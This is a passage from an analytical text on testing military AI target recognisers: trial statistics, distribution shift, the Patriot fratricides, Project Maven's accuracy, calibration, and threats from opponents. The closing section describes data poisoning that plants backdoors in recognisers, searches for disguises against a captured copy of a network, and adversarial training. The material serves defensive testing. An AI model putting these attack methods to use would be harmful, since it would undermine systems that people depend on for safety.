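| Failure rate supported at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failure | Time at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
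| At most 1% | 299 | 30 days |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 days |
| At most 0.01% | 29,956 | 8.2 years |

"95% confidence" means that a drone which only just missed the limit would have passed the test no more than one time in twenty. It does not mean a 95% chance that the drone meets the limit. The same formula also gives the failure rates that a small sample can rule out. Twenty flights without a failure rule out only rates above about 14%, and ten rule out only those above about 26%.

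Allowing for even one failure makes the campaign considerably longer. To support a failure rate of at most 1%, the drone needs 473 trials if the plan allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. The testers must choose the plan before they start. Suppose they plan for 299 flights without a failure, see one failure and then extend the campaign to 473. Under that policy, a drone with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it could still pass after failing once in the first 299 flights.

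The test can also reject good drones. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 flights. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to ask for fewer flights or a narrow definition of failure. An army should write that definition before the first flight, including whether a near miss counts.

Testing alone cannot show that a failure is very rare. Civil aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. To show this by test flights, a manufacturer would need some three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore rely on analysis of the design and on long experience with its components. This approach helps less with a learned model, which has no written rules to analyse.

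Another calculation shows how weak a clean record can be as a forecast. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. After *n* trials without failure, the chance that the next *m* also go without failure is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 perfect flights, the chance of another 1,000 perfect flights is about 50%. Raising it to 99% would take roughly 99,000 perfect flights. Engineers with good reasons to expect a low failure rate may start from a more favourable assumption, but then part of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the flights.

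### Three assumptions that military tests break

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions are randomly sampled from those of actual use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Military testing rarely meets any of these assumptions.

Trials on the same day share the weather, the crew and usually the target vehicles. If the range owns six old tanks, 299 flights reveal a lot about those six tanks and not much about others. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for trials that come in batches of *m*, where ρ measures how strongly results within a batch resemble each other:

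effective number = n / ( 1 + (m − 1) · ρ )

In a hypothetical trial of 300 flights, thirty a day for ten days, with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between flights on the same day, the effective number of independent flights is 44. If every flight succeeds, the results support a failure rate of at most 6.6%, compared with 1% if all 300 flights had been independent.

Field trials also leave out some wartime conditions. Test staff avoid sandstorms and cannot fill a village with real families. Suppose 10% of wartime missions take place in conditions that the trials never included, a simple case of distribution shift (a difference between the data a system was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use). The 299 perfect flights provide no evidence about those missions, so in the worst case the drone fails on all of them. The upper limit that the trials support for the overall failure rate is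 then 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. More flights in the same conditions could not bring that limit below 10%. An opponent who learns what the trials left out can also make those conditions more common.

Software updates violate the third assumption. Retraining can change the network's answer to any picture, so strictly speaking the count of perfect flights returns to zero. An army that updates the drone monthly and wants to support a 1% limit after each update would have to fly 3,588 trials a year. In practice, engineers rerun a fixed set of old tests and look for changes, which is sensible but checks only for the mistakes they thought of when they assembled the set. They can avoid some of the retesting by keeping critical software separate from the rest, a method listed in the Department of Defense guidebook. Evidence about the flight controls might then remain valid after a change to the recogniser.

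### Choosing a few trials out of 59,049

Testers who cannot fly at random over a real battlefield can still choose their test conditions carefully. Suppose they list ten factors that might matter, such as light, dust, altitude and camouflage, and give each three levels. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and trying each once would take about 16 years at ten flights a day.

Designed experiments reduce the number by changing several factors at once in a balanced pattern. Three factors with two levels each are enough to show how this works. There are eight combinations, but four flights can do much of the job:

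| Flight | Light | Air | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Bare |
| 2 | Day | Dusty | Netted |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Netted |
| 4 | Night | Dusty | Bare |

Two flights are by day and two by night. In each pair, one flight is in clear air and the other in dust, and one uses a bare vehicle and the other a netted one. If the drone does worse at night, the testers can attribute this to darkness rather than dust, as long as the factors do not interact much. With ten factors at three levels each, a balanced design of 27 flights can separate the average effects in the same way. The testers would still repeat each flight several times to tell real effects from chance.

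Combinatorial coverage uses similar patterns to find failures rather than measure averages. The four flights above include every pair of conditions, such as night with netting or dust with daylight. Ten factors at three levels each have 405 such pairs, and 15 well-chosen flights can cover them all. This catches any failure that one condition or a pair of conditions always triggers. But a network that fails only on a netted vehicle at night in dust would pass all four flights in the table. Covering every set of three conditions takes more flights, and covering every set of four takes even more.

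Both methods work only for factors that somebody has listed. The network that missed every vehicle with a cage on its roof would do well in either kind of trial if nobody had thought of cages. Neither method yields a failure rate directly, because the testers chose the conditions deliberately. To estimate one, they must weight the result for each condition by how common that condition will be in the war, which they again have to guess.

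### Checking the simulator

A computer can simulate a million drone flights across all 59,049 combinations, which almost eliminates statistical uncertainty about how often the simulated drone fails, but the real drone may fail at a different rate. If 0.1% of simulated flights fail, and dust that the programmers left out of the simulation makes another 2% of real flights fail, a hundred million more simulated flights will still give a failure rate of 0.1%.

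Testers usually check a simulator by flying some missions both in the simulator and in reality, then comparing the results. If the simulator predicts the outcomes of fifty real daytime flights very well, that is good evidence that it will predict other daytime flights, but weaker evidence that it will predict night flights. Testers rely most on the simulator for missions that are too dangerous or expensive to fly, and they have no real flights to compare with those simulations.

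Learned models are harder to test in simulation. A conventional guidance computer receives a few numbers, such as speed and height, which a simulator can reproduce well. The drone's network receives an entire image and may respond to details that people wouldn't notice. A rendered tank can look perfect to engineers but lack faint sensor noise or have unnaturally sharp edges, and these differences can affect the network's score. The drone might therefore perform better or worse in simulation than in the field.

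Seif and colleagues want testers to combine evidence from models of different fidelity, from crude simulations up to live flights, and to collect it throughout development. For example, testers can use a simulator to search for the system's weak spots, then test those in the few live flights available. A failure confirmed in a live flight is real even if the simulator is poor. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence, because it depends on the simulator being accurate.

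### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot classified objects on its radar using rules written by people, not a learned model, which ought to have made it easier to test than the drone. Much of the inquiry material is still secret, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. But the public accounts agree on most of what happened.

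On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired in what they took to be self-defence. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer recognised such missiles partly by their flight profile. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The software apparently did what its specification required, so more verification would not have helped.

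Several safeguards then failed together. Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers a coded radio challenge. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted challenge but lacked the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

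*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The longer list is more useful to testers because transponders will sometimes fail in any war, and the other safeguards exist for that reason.

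The second shooting followed from an attempt to prevent another one. Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that commanders ordered units to keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody had taken a second look. Later, radar interference created a false track that the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile at the expected location, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

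The standby order had changed the system, although the software stayed the same. Earlier trials with launchers at "ready" could not have shown what would happen when an officer brought them up from standby during an alarm. The count of trials should therefore restart whenever procedures or code change.

### What the operators assumed

The crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board thought that if the crew that fired on the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board said the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments, but either is a short time to overrule a computer they had learned to trust.

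Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People watch the system less closely and accept its recommendations without looking for evidence against them. Patriot encouraged both habits. The general who asked for a study of the shootings described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Better training helps but may not eliminate the bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that interface design contributes to it even among highly trained users such as pilots.

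Automation bias matters to testers because armies often count the operator as a safeguard. Suppose a computer mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 tracks. If the operator catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the system shoots at a friendly aircraft once in 100,000 tracks. If the operator catches only one in twenty, it does so about once in 10,500 tracks, which is hardly better than the computer alone.

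Testers could measure the operator's share of this cheaply by feeding false tracks into a simulator and counting how many the crews catch. If the crews caught all of 29 false tracks, the formula above would support a miss rate of at most 10% at 95% confidence. The crews would have to be typical, and the false tracks would have to come after hours of quiet, since people who expect a trick are more alert than people on an ordinary night shift.

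### What the earlier tests had missed

Earlier tests had caught some of the problems. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks, but developers did not fully correct this in software upgrades, and operator training never covered it. According to the Defense Science Board, many training exercises had also shown that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly, and the board's members were puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it.

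These faults seemed tolerable because the Army expected operators to compensate for the computer's mistakes, but Hawley says that it never tested this assumption in trials. Its test planners classed soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than as part of how well the system worked. They also relied heavily on questionnaires, which cannot show how a crew that has never seen a false missile track would respond to one.

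Wrongful shootings were also too rare per flight for testers to detect easily. During the thirty days of the campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two wrongful shootings were therefore 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements, but only one for every 20,500 friendly sorties. To show beforehand that the rate per sortie was no higher than that, testers would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights without a shooting. This figure is only a rough guide, because some sorties never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

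Flight tests with live missiles could not have supplied such numbers. The think tank CSIS lists six for the newest interceptor between July 2000 and October 2001, each against one or a few targets. They showed whether the interceptor could hit a missile or an aircraft sent up as a target. Such tests are necessary, but they show little about whether Patriot would avoid firing at the thousands of aircraft it should not hit.

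*Machine Failing* (2024) examines four cases, including the Patriot shootings, in which the way armed forces buy and develop software contributed to accidents or helped avoid them. Another is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. Hawley likewise traces the Patriot crews' errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. He might be expected to stress such causes, since he spent his career studying how people work with machines and had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board, whose members included missile engineers and retired generals, also called for more operator control and better training.

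The Army later wrote new software to fix the faults and tested it with troops in 2006. Hawley, who took part, says that simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software mostly left out the problems with operators and training. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events went off script. A Patriot crew had mistaken a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile in 2003, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, was still recommending in its report for fiscal year 2017 that the Army fly a test against an anti-radiation missile target to validate its models and simulations.

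The same weaknesses contributed to a more recent shooting at sea. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that investigators found the incident entirely avoidable and that it followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Task & Purpose reports that the ship's IFF equipment had defects and that the crew had fewer chances than planned to train with the carrier's aircraft before sailing.

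## When the battlefield differs from the test data

A drone that completes 299 perfect flights over dry farmland in August may fail in January, when snow covers the fields and half the tanks have lost their turrets. This kind of change, called distribution shift, takes several forms, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Changed inputs, changed frequencies and changed meaning

The same target can produce a different image when conditions or equipment change. Smoke hides part of a tank's outline, snow covers the brown ground that appeared under tanks in the training images, and a new camera records the same hull in slightly different shades. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* (2021) describes a hypothetical robot whose vision system was trained in the desert glare of White Sands Missile Range and then misreads a headlight's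 reflection on a foggy morning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone labels 98% of vehicles correctly in clear air and 70% in smoke. If *s* is the share of vehicles it sees through smoke, then

accuracy = 98% · (1 − s) + 70% · s

Accuracy is 95.2% when 10% of cases involve smoke and 81.2% when 60% do. An army that needs 90% accuracy can accept smoke in up to about 29% of cases. Staff officers can calculate this limit only if the testers included smoke and scored those cases separately. They must also assume that battlefield smoke resembles the smoke on the test range, but smoke from a burning oil depot may be much harder to see through than smoke from a grenade.

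When frequencies change, each kind of object looks the same as it did in testing but appears more or less often. Tanks may make up half the vehicles on a test range, because the testers put them there, but only one in a hundred on a main road near a town.

The right label for a picture can change even when the picture does not. If an army short of transport requisitions timber lorries to carry shells, a network trained on peacetime pictures will go on labelling them civilian, even in clear air. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite mistake. An intelligence system may mark people who customarily carry arms as threats if its training data left out their cultures.

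Human records can go wrong in the same way. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated it from the rest sometime between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the US military had taken the building's coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. Former officials blamed the people who kept the data rather than the AI in the targeting software. If they are right, the case shows that a label can stay wrong for years after a building's use has changed, but it is not evidence about recognisers.

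### Rare targets and false alarms

A change in how common targets are can make a recogniser useless, even if it performs as well as before on each object. For example, a hypothetical recogniser detects 95% of targets, raises a false alarm on 2% of everything else, and processes 10,000 objects in two different places.

| | Half the objects are targets | One object in a hundred is a target |
|---|---|---|
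| Targets present | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 4,750 | 95 |
| False alerts | 100 | 198 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 98% | 32% |

The recogniser treats each tank and each tractor exactly as before. In the second place, though, there are so many more tractors that a 2% false alarm rate produces twice as many alerts as the tanks do. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect, and a short formula captures it. Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *t* the share of objects that are targets. The odds that an alert is correct are

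odds = (d / f) · t / (1 − t)

Testers can measure *d/f*, which is 47.5 here, but *t* depends on the enemy and the local population. If one object in a hundred is a target, the recogniser would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02%, a hundredth of its current rate, for 98% of its alerts to be correct. By the rule of three, testers would have to show it about 15,000 harmless objects without a single false alarm to support that figure.

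Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017 to find objects in drone video, had a similar problem in its first year. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says that special operations troops in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after the troops had found some use for it, more than half of its detections were wrong.

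The two accounts may describe different software in different places, but they need not conflict. If one object in fifty is a target, and a recogniser detects 80% of targets with a 2% false alarm rate, 55% of its alerts will be false. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), an unsigned magazine review of the same book, reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it went into use in Ukraine. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce a thousand false detections. If the area held fifty tanks and the software found them all, fewer than one alert in twenty would be correct.

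An analyst can often tolerate false alerts. Kraus reports that during one early raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, and a detection like that may justify checking many alerts that turn out to be rocks. An autonomous weapon has no analyst to discard those alerts, so the same share of false alerts could result in wrongful attacks.

### A bound on error in the field

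In 2010 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its test data. For a recogniser that answers only yes or no, it reads

field error ≤ test error + G + λ

The test error is the share of test pictures that the network gets wrong. G measures how much the test pictures and field pictures differ in their effect on networks of the same design. Two such networks, each with its own internal numbers, may disagree on one share of the test pictures and a different share of the field pictures. G is the largest difference between those two shares that any pair can produce. (The original writes G as half of a quantity called a divergence.) The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and field error that any single network of that design could achieve.

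Call the network that achieves λ the best network. In the field, the drone's network can be wrong only where it disagrees with the best network or where the best network is wrong. The two disagree in the field at most G more often than on the test pictures. On the test pictures, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their test errors. Adding the best network's field error, G and the two test errors gives the bound. With an invented test error of 2%, a G of 15% and a λ of 3%, the drone's field error can be at most 20%.

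Smoke and snow mainly increase G, and so can a change in the proportion of tanks. A change in what a picture means increases λ. Suppose timber lorries make up 10% of the pictures both in testing and in the field. All of them were civilian in testing, but the enemy has since requisitioned every one. The pictures are identical, so G is zero, and engineers who compared the two sets without labels would find no difference. But any network that labels the lorries correctly in one setting gets them wrong in the other, so λ is at least 10%.

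Before deployment, testers know only the test error. To estimate G, they need pictures from the coming battlefield, which do not exist before the fighting starts. To estimate λ, they also need correct labels for those pictures, which may never be available. Testers can use pictures from an exercise instead, but the bound then applies to the exercise rather than the battlefield.

Large networks are so flexible that two of them could agree on every desert picture and disagree on every snowy one. G is then close to 100%, and the bound allows the drone to be wrong every time in the snow. The bound is only an upper limit, so the network may lose very little accuracy there. The theorem explains why field error can exceed test error, but an army can't use it to forecast by how much.

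### The Air Force recogniser and Project Maven

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which an experimental target recogniser failed badly after a seemingly small change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first worked with one sensor's oblique views of a single surface-to-surface missile. It was then given data from a different sensor and had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time but was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

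Simpson blamed the training data, and that is probably correct. But the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. The account also comes from a general's spoken summary, not a test report with a count of images. It is good evidence that a recogniser can fail badly while reporting high confidence, but only weak evidence of how often that happens.

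In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said that Maven algorithms that had become good enough in desert conditions fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing battle damage.

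Soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, or 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results* (York, 2024).

| Setting | Reported success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First combat trials, late 2017 | About 80% | Trajectory Magazine |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
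| Ukraine, early in the 2022 invasion | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tanks, all conditions, reported in 2024 | About 60% | York |
| Tanks in snow, reported in 2024 | 30% | York |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the software and the objects changed between them, and "success" may mean the share of targets found in one row and the share of correct labels in another. The figures also reached the public through journalists, without the images behind them. York's most important omission is a figure for soldiers in snow, since people also find white vehicles on white ground hard to see. If soldiers dropped from 84% to 50% on the same pictures, the snow would account for much of Maven's fall. If they still scored 80%, the network itself would have a problem. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled because it lacked a human baseline.

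Still, every comparison of familiar with unfamiliar ground shows a large drop in performance. More recent accounts describe improvement, but the problem remains. From 2023 the US military collected many images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. But The Wire China's interview also describes accuracy as still short of what anyone would want, and a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking on a vessel with only one camera. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the drones the United States is developing for the Pacific. She partly attributes this to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so distribution shift is not the only cause.

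In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) argue that the Pentagon's usual measure of technological maturity misses this sort of failure. Technology readiness levels run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operations. A recogniser could reach level 7 by working as a prototype in an operational environment and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey want a separate check that the training and test data are large, varied and accurate enough for the intended mission. That check would have caught the Air Force's mistake if someone had known which sensor the mission would use.

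### Why military data are scarce and soon out of date

An army can't photograph Russian missile launchers from every side the way a self-driving car company can send out more cars to film pedestrians. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out that armed forces often have many images of one type, such as overhead views from satellites and drones, and very few of any other, because nobody on the battlefield needed the other types.

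Even the images that exist may be unusable. Maven's founders had access to several years of drone video, but it was old and stored in cupboards, and they could not feed it into current systems. Images also need labels. The team first asked volunteers from the armed services to add them, but their work was inconsistent, and they sometimes wrote expletives on the pictures out of boredom. Commercial firms did better, though not uniformly. The agency that now runs part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, according to The Wire China.

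According to Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns*, the UNIDIR study of data problems, an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant and accurate, and that match the data for which developers built and tested it. Spazian and colleagues list the common problems: incomplete data, poor-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment. They add that testing cannot necessarily validate a complex system against every such problem in a complex environment. In war, these problems also occur together. For example, a drone with a cracked lens (poor quality) may be looking through trees (incomplete) at a vehicle that entered service last month (mismatch).

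Popular Science quotes Holland Michel on a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports a very low chance of civilians in an area. Soldiers acting on the report would not necessarily know it was faulty, and they might have no time to check in a fast-moving fight. If testing had revealed the fault, they could at least watch for it.

Accurate data also goes out of date during a war. Crews weld cages onto their vehicles, armies field captured vehicles, and shelling reduces villages in last year's pictures to rubble. Stored target lists go out of date too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that, after the Minab strike, targeting experts suggested software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies for a person to review. The school there had its own website, so such a check might have worked. It would help less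 with a requisitioned lorry, which would not appear on a map.

Developers fill some of the gaps with synthetic data, which UNIDIR's *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* defines as artificial data meant to reproduce the characteristics of real datasets. An artist or a program can show a rare launcher in snow, at dusk, from forty angles, without anyone having to photograph a real one. The accuracy of the images depends on what their makers know about the launcher, and faint rendering errors can affect a network as they do in a simulator. Synthetic images also make poor test data if they come from the program that produced the training images, because the network may have learned only that program's style.

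### Wider data and retraining in the field

Training on more kinds of data reduces distribution shift for the conditions that somebody thinks to include, but it can't be shown to cover the rest. If smoke, snow and green backgrounds are in the training set, they are no longer unfamiliar, and the Chinese destroyer is a fair example of what determined collection can achieve. But a model that handles one hard distinction may fail an easy one. Popular Science describes a sales demonstration in October 2020 in which an executive boasted that his company's algorithm could tell military from civilian vehicles. In the same video, the algorithm marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

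Some gaps between test data and the battlefield are easier to close with hardware. A drone boat with several lenses can keep tracking when spray covers one of them, while a boat with a single lens would need a network that can track despite water on the lens.

Retraining in the field uses pictures from the actual war, so developers don't have to guess what the battlefield will look like. In 2022 the US team supporting Ukraine gathered satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms on them. Bateman and Manson describe retraining overnight, while The Wire China emphasizes that recovery took time. Both can be true, because people have to collect and label the pictures before retraining can start. By May, about three months into the invasion, the Americans were frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine,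 and Kraus reports a record of 267 in one day.

That is the best evidence for retraining in war, but it is incomplete. The number of possible targets passed on does not show how many were real. Manson says that the detection scores began to recover, but not how far, and two years later York still reported 30% for tanks in snow. A column of tanks on a road is also unusually easy to photograph and label. Images of the same vehicles hidden singly in tree lines would have been more useful for training the network, but the vehicles would have taken far longer to find.

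The delay for retraining and testing a model may matter most in the first week of a war, when commanders want speed and the model has not yet been trained on data about the enemy. An army that retrains a model overnight will not have time to measure its new failure rate before using it.

### Calibrated confidence and abstention

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Engineers can usually calibrate a model approximately by comparing its scores with its results on held-out pictures and rescaling the scores to match. This adjustment is only reliable for similar pictures. The Air Force recogniser's scores were off by about 65 percentage points, and an adjustment based on its original oblique views could not be expected to correct them for a new sensor overhead.

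Even a change in how often targets appear is enough to undo calibration. The recogniser in the table could correctly give its alerts a confidence of 98% on the range, but alerts with the same stated confidence would be right only 32% of the time on the road. Engineers can correct for this by putting the new value of *t* into the odds formula, but they need to know that value. If staff believe that one vehicle in twenty is a target when the truth is one in a hundred, the corrected confidence would be 71%, still more than twice the true figure.

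Abstention means the model declines to label a picture and either passes it to a person or does nothing. The simplest rule is to abstain when the model's confidence score is below a threshold, but this fails if the model is confidently wrong. So engineers add an out-of-distribution detector, which separately checks whether a picture resembles the training data. One type measures how far the picture is from the training pictures in the model's internal representation. Another trains a second network to redraw familiar pictures and flags any picture it redraws badly.

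Such a detector also makes mistakes, and rare events cause it the same trouble as rare targets. Suppose it flags 90% of unfamiliar pictures and 5% of familiar ones, and that 100 pictures in 10,000 are unfamiliar. It will flag 90 unfamiliar pictures and 495 familiar ones, so about 85% of its flags are false alarms, and it will miss the other ten unfamiliar pictures. After the first snowfall, nearly every picture is unfamiliar. The detector may then be right almost every time it flags a picture, but the drone will abstain from nearly everything, and a commander under attack will be tempted to switch the detector off.

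Nobody can measure the 90% in general, either. Engineers test the detector on unfamiliar pictures they can think of, such as fog, snow or a foreign tank, and a good result is evidence that it works on those. The requisitioned timber lorry would pass every version of the check, because the network's training data includes thousands of similar lorries and supports classifying them as harmless with high confidence.

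## When an opponent tries to make the system fail

Suppose a drone ignores timber lorries but identifies every other vehicle correctly. If timber lorries make up one in 10,000 of the vehicles the testers expect, the drone's average error is 0.01%. An opponent short of transport might requisition some timber lorries without knowing about the flaw. If it found out, it would move as many shells as possible by timber lorry, and if it moved them all that way, the drone would miss every shipment. The 0.01% is correct for the expected mix of vehicles, but it puts no limit on the error rate in combat because the opponent can change the mix.

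An opponent can also search for failures. Suppose one disguise in 10,000 defeats the drone's network, and the opponent has a copy of the network running on a computer. The opponent then has a 95% chance of finding one within 29,956 random tries, by the formula for trials without a failure. Testers would need more than eight years to fly that many trials, but the opponent can run them in five minutes at a hundred pictures a second. Testers can run the same search on their own computers, but they have to find every disguise that works, while the opponent needs only one. A competent opponent will also be faster, because improving a disguise that nearly works is quicker than guessing at random.

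### What an opponent must know

| Interference | Effect | What the opponent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | Hides a target or changes its appearance | Which sensors are looking, and roughly from where |
| Decoys | Present a false target | What the real target looks like to those sensors |
| Adversarial inputs | Make a particular model err through a calculated change | How the model, or a similar one, responds to many trial inputs |
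| Data poisoning | Corrupts the examples a model learns from | Where the developers get their data, and how to alter it |
| Jamming | Drowns out a signal | Which signal the system depends on |
| Spoofing | Supplies a false signal that the system accepts | What a genuine signal looks like |

Camouflage and decoys are the oldest methods and need no knowledge of AI. If an army puts out forty convincing decoys beside ten tanks, about four in five of a drone's attacks will hit decoys, whatever software it runs.

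An adversarial input is an input altered on purpose to make a model err. The term usually refers to a calculated alteration, such as a faint change to many pixels or a printed patch that looks meaningless to people. The calculation is easiest for an attacker who can read the network's internal numbers, harder for one who can only run the network and see its outputs, and hardest for one who can only watch the drone fly. A captured drone could provide either of the first two kinds of access. An attacker without one can build a similar network, find an alteration that fools it, and hope the same alteration fools the real network.

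Data poisoning happens before the drone takes off. An opponent who slips altered pictures into the training set can plant a backdoor, which leaves the network working normally until a chosen mark appears in view. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, since the test pictures do not contain the mark. The opponent may not need to break into a database if the army retrains its model overnight on pictures from the front, because the opponent can partly stage the scenes in those pictures.

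*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight points where an attacker could interfere, from the scenery in front of the sensor to the stored data and the finished model. Nathaniel Bastian is a US Army lieutenant colonel who runs the SABER programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he says earlier work focused too much on the model and neglected everything around it.

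Opponents can also combine methods. Bastian's plans include a drone that loses contact with its human controller because of jamming and has to continue by itself while attackers manipulate what its sensors pick up. Even if the jamming doesn't damage the drone, it cuts off the person who might have noticed the manipulation.

### Robust error and adversarial training

The robust error is the worst error W(x), introduced earlier, averaged over the expected pictures:

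robust error = Σ p(x) · max over d in D of L( f(x + d), y(x) )

In the robust error, the opponent chooses the disturbance *d*, but the pictures still turn up with their usual frequencies *p(x)*. A real opponent also has some control over those frequencies, for instance by moving tanks only in dust. The set *D* is also the testers' guess at what the opponent can do. For both reasons, the error in combat can be higher than the robust error.

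Engineers use adversarial training to reduce robust error directly. For each training picture, they search *D* for the disturbance that causes the largest penalty, then adjust the network so that it labels the disturbed picture correctly. They must repeat the search throughout training because each adjustment can create new weak points. If a search takes ten steps, and each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, the whole process needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The network also often loses some accuracy on undisturbed pictures.

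The search may also miss the worst disturbance. The network then learns to resist the disturbances that the search does find, and testers who use the same search method will overestimate its robustness. Military data are often poor, and Tamponi and colleagues report that poor training data make the problem worse, because they lead engineers to overestimate robustness on the basis of weak attacks.

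A search therefore gives only a lower bound on the robust error. To get an upper bound, engineers need a proof that covers every disturbance in *D*.

### A certificate and a tarpaulin

Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for small changes to pixels. Engineers make many copies of a picture, add random noise to every pixel, and have the network label each copy. The most common label becomes the system's answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and let *p* be the chance that a noisy copy gets the most common label.

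Now an opponent adds a disturbance *d*. Its size |d| is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. If |d| is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the altered picture look much like the noisy copies of the original, so the network must label most of them the same way. In the worst case, the share with the original label falls from *p* to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |d| / σ )

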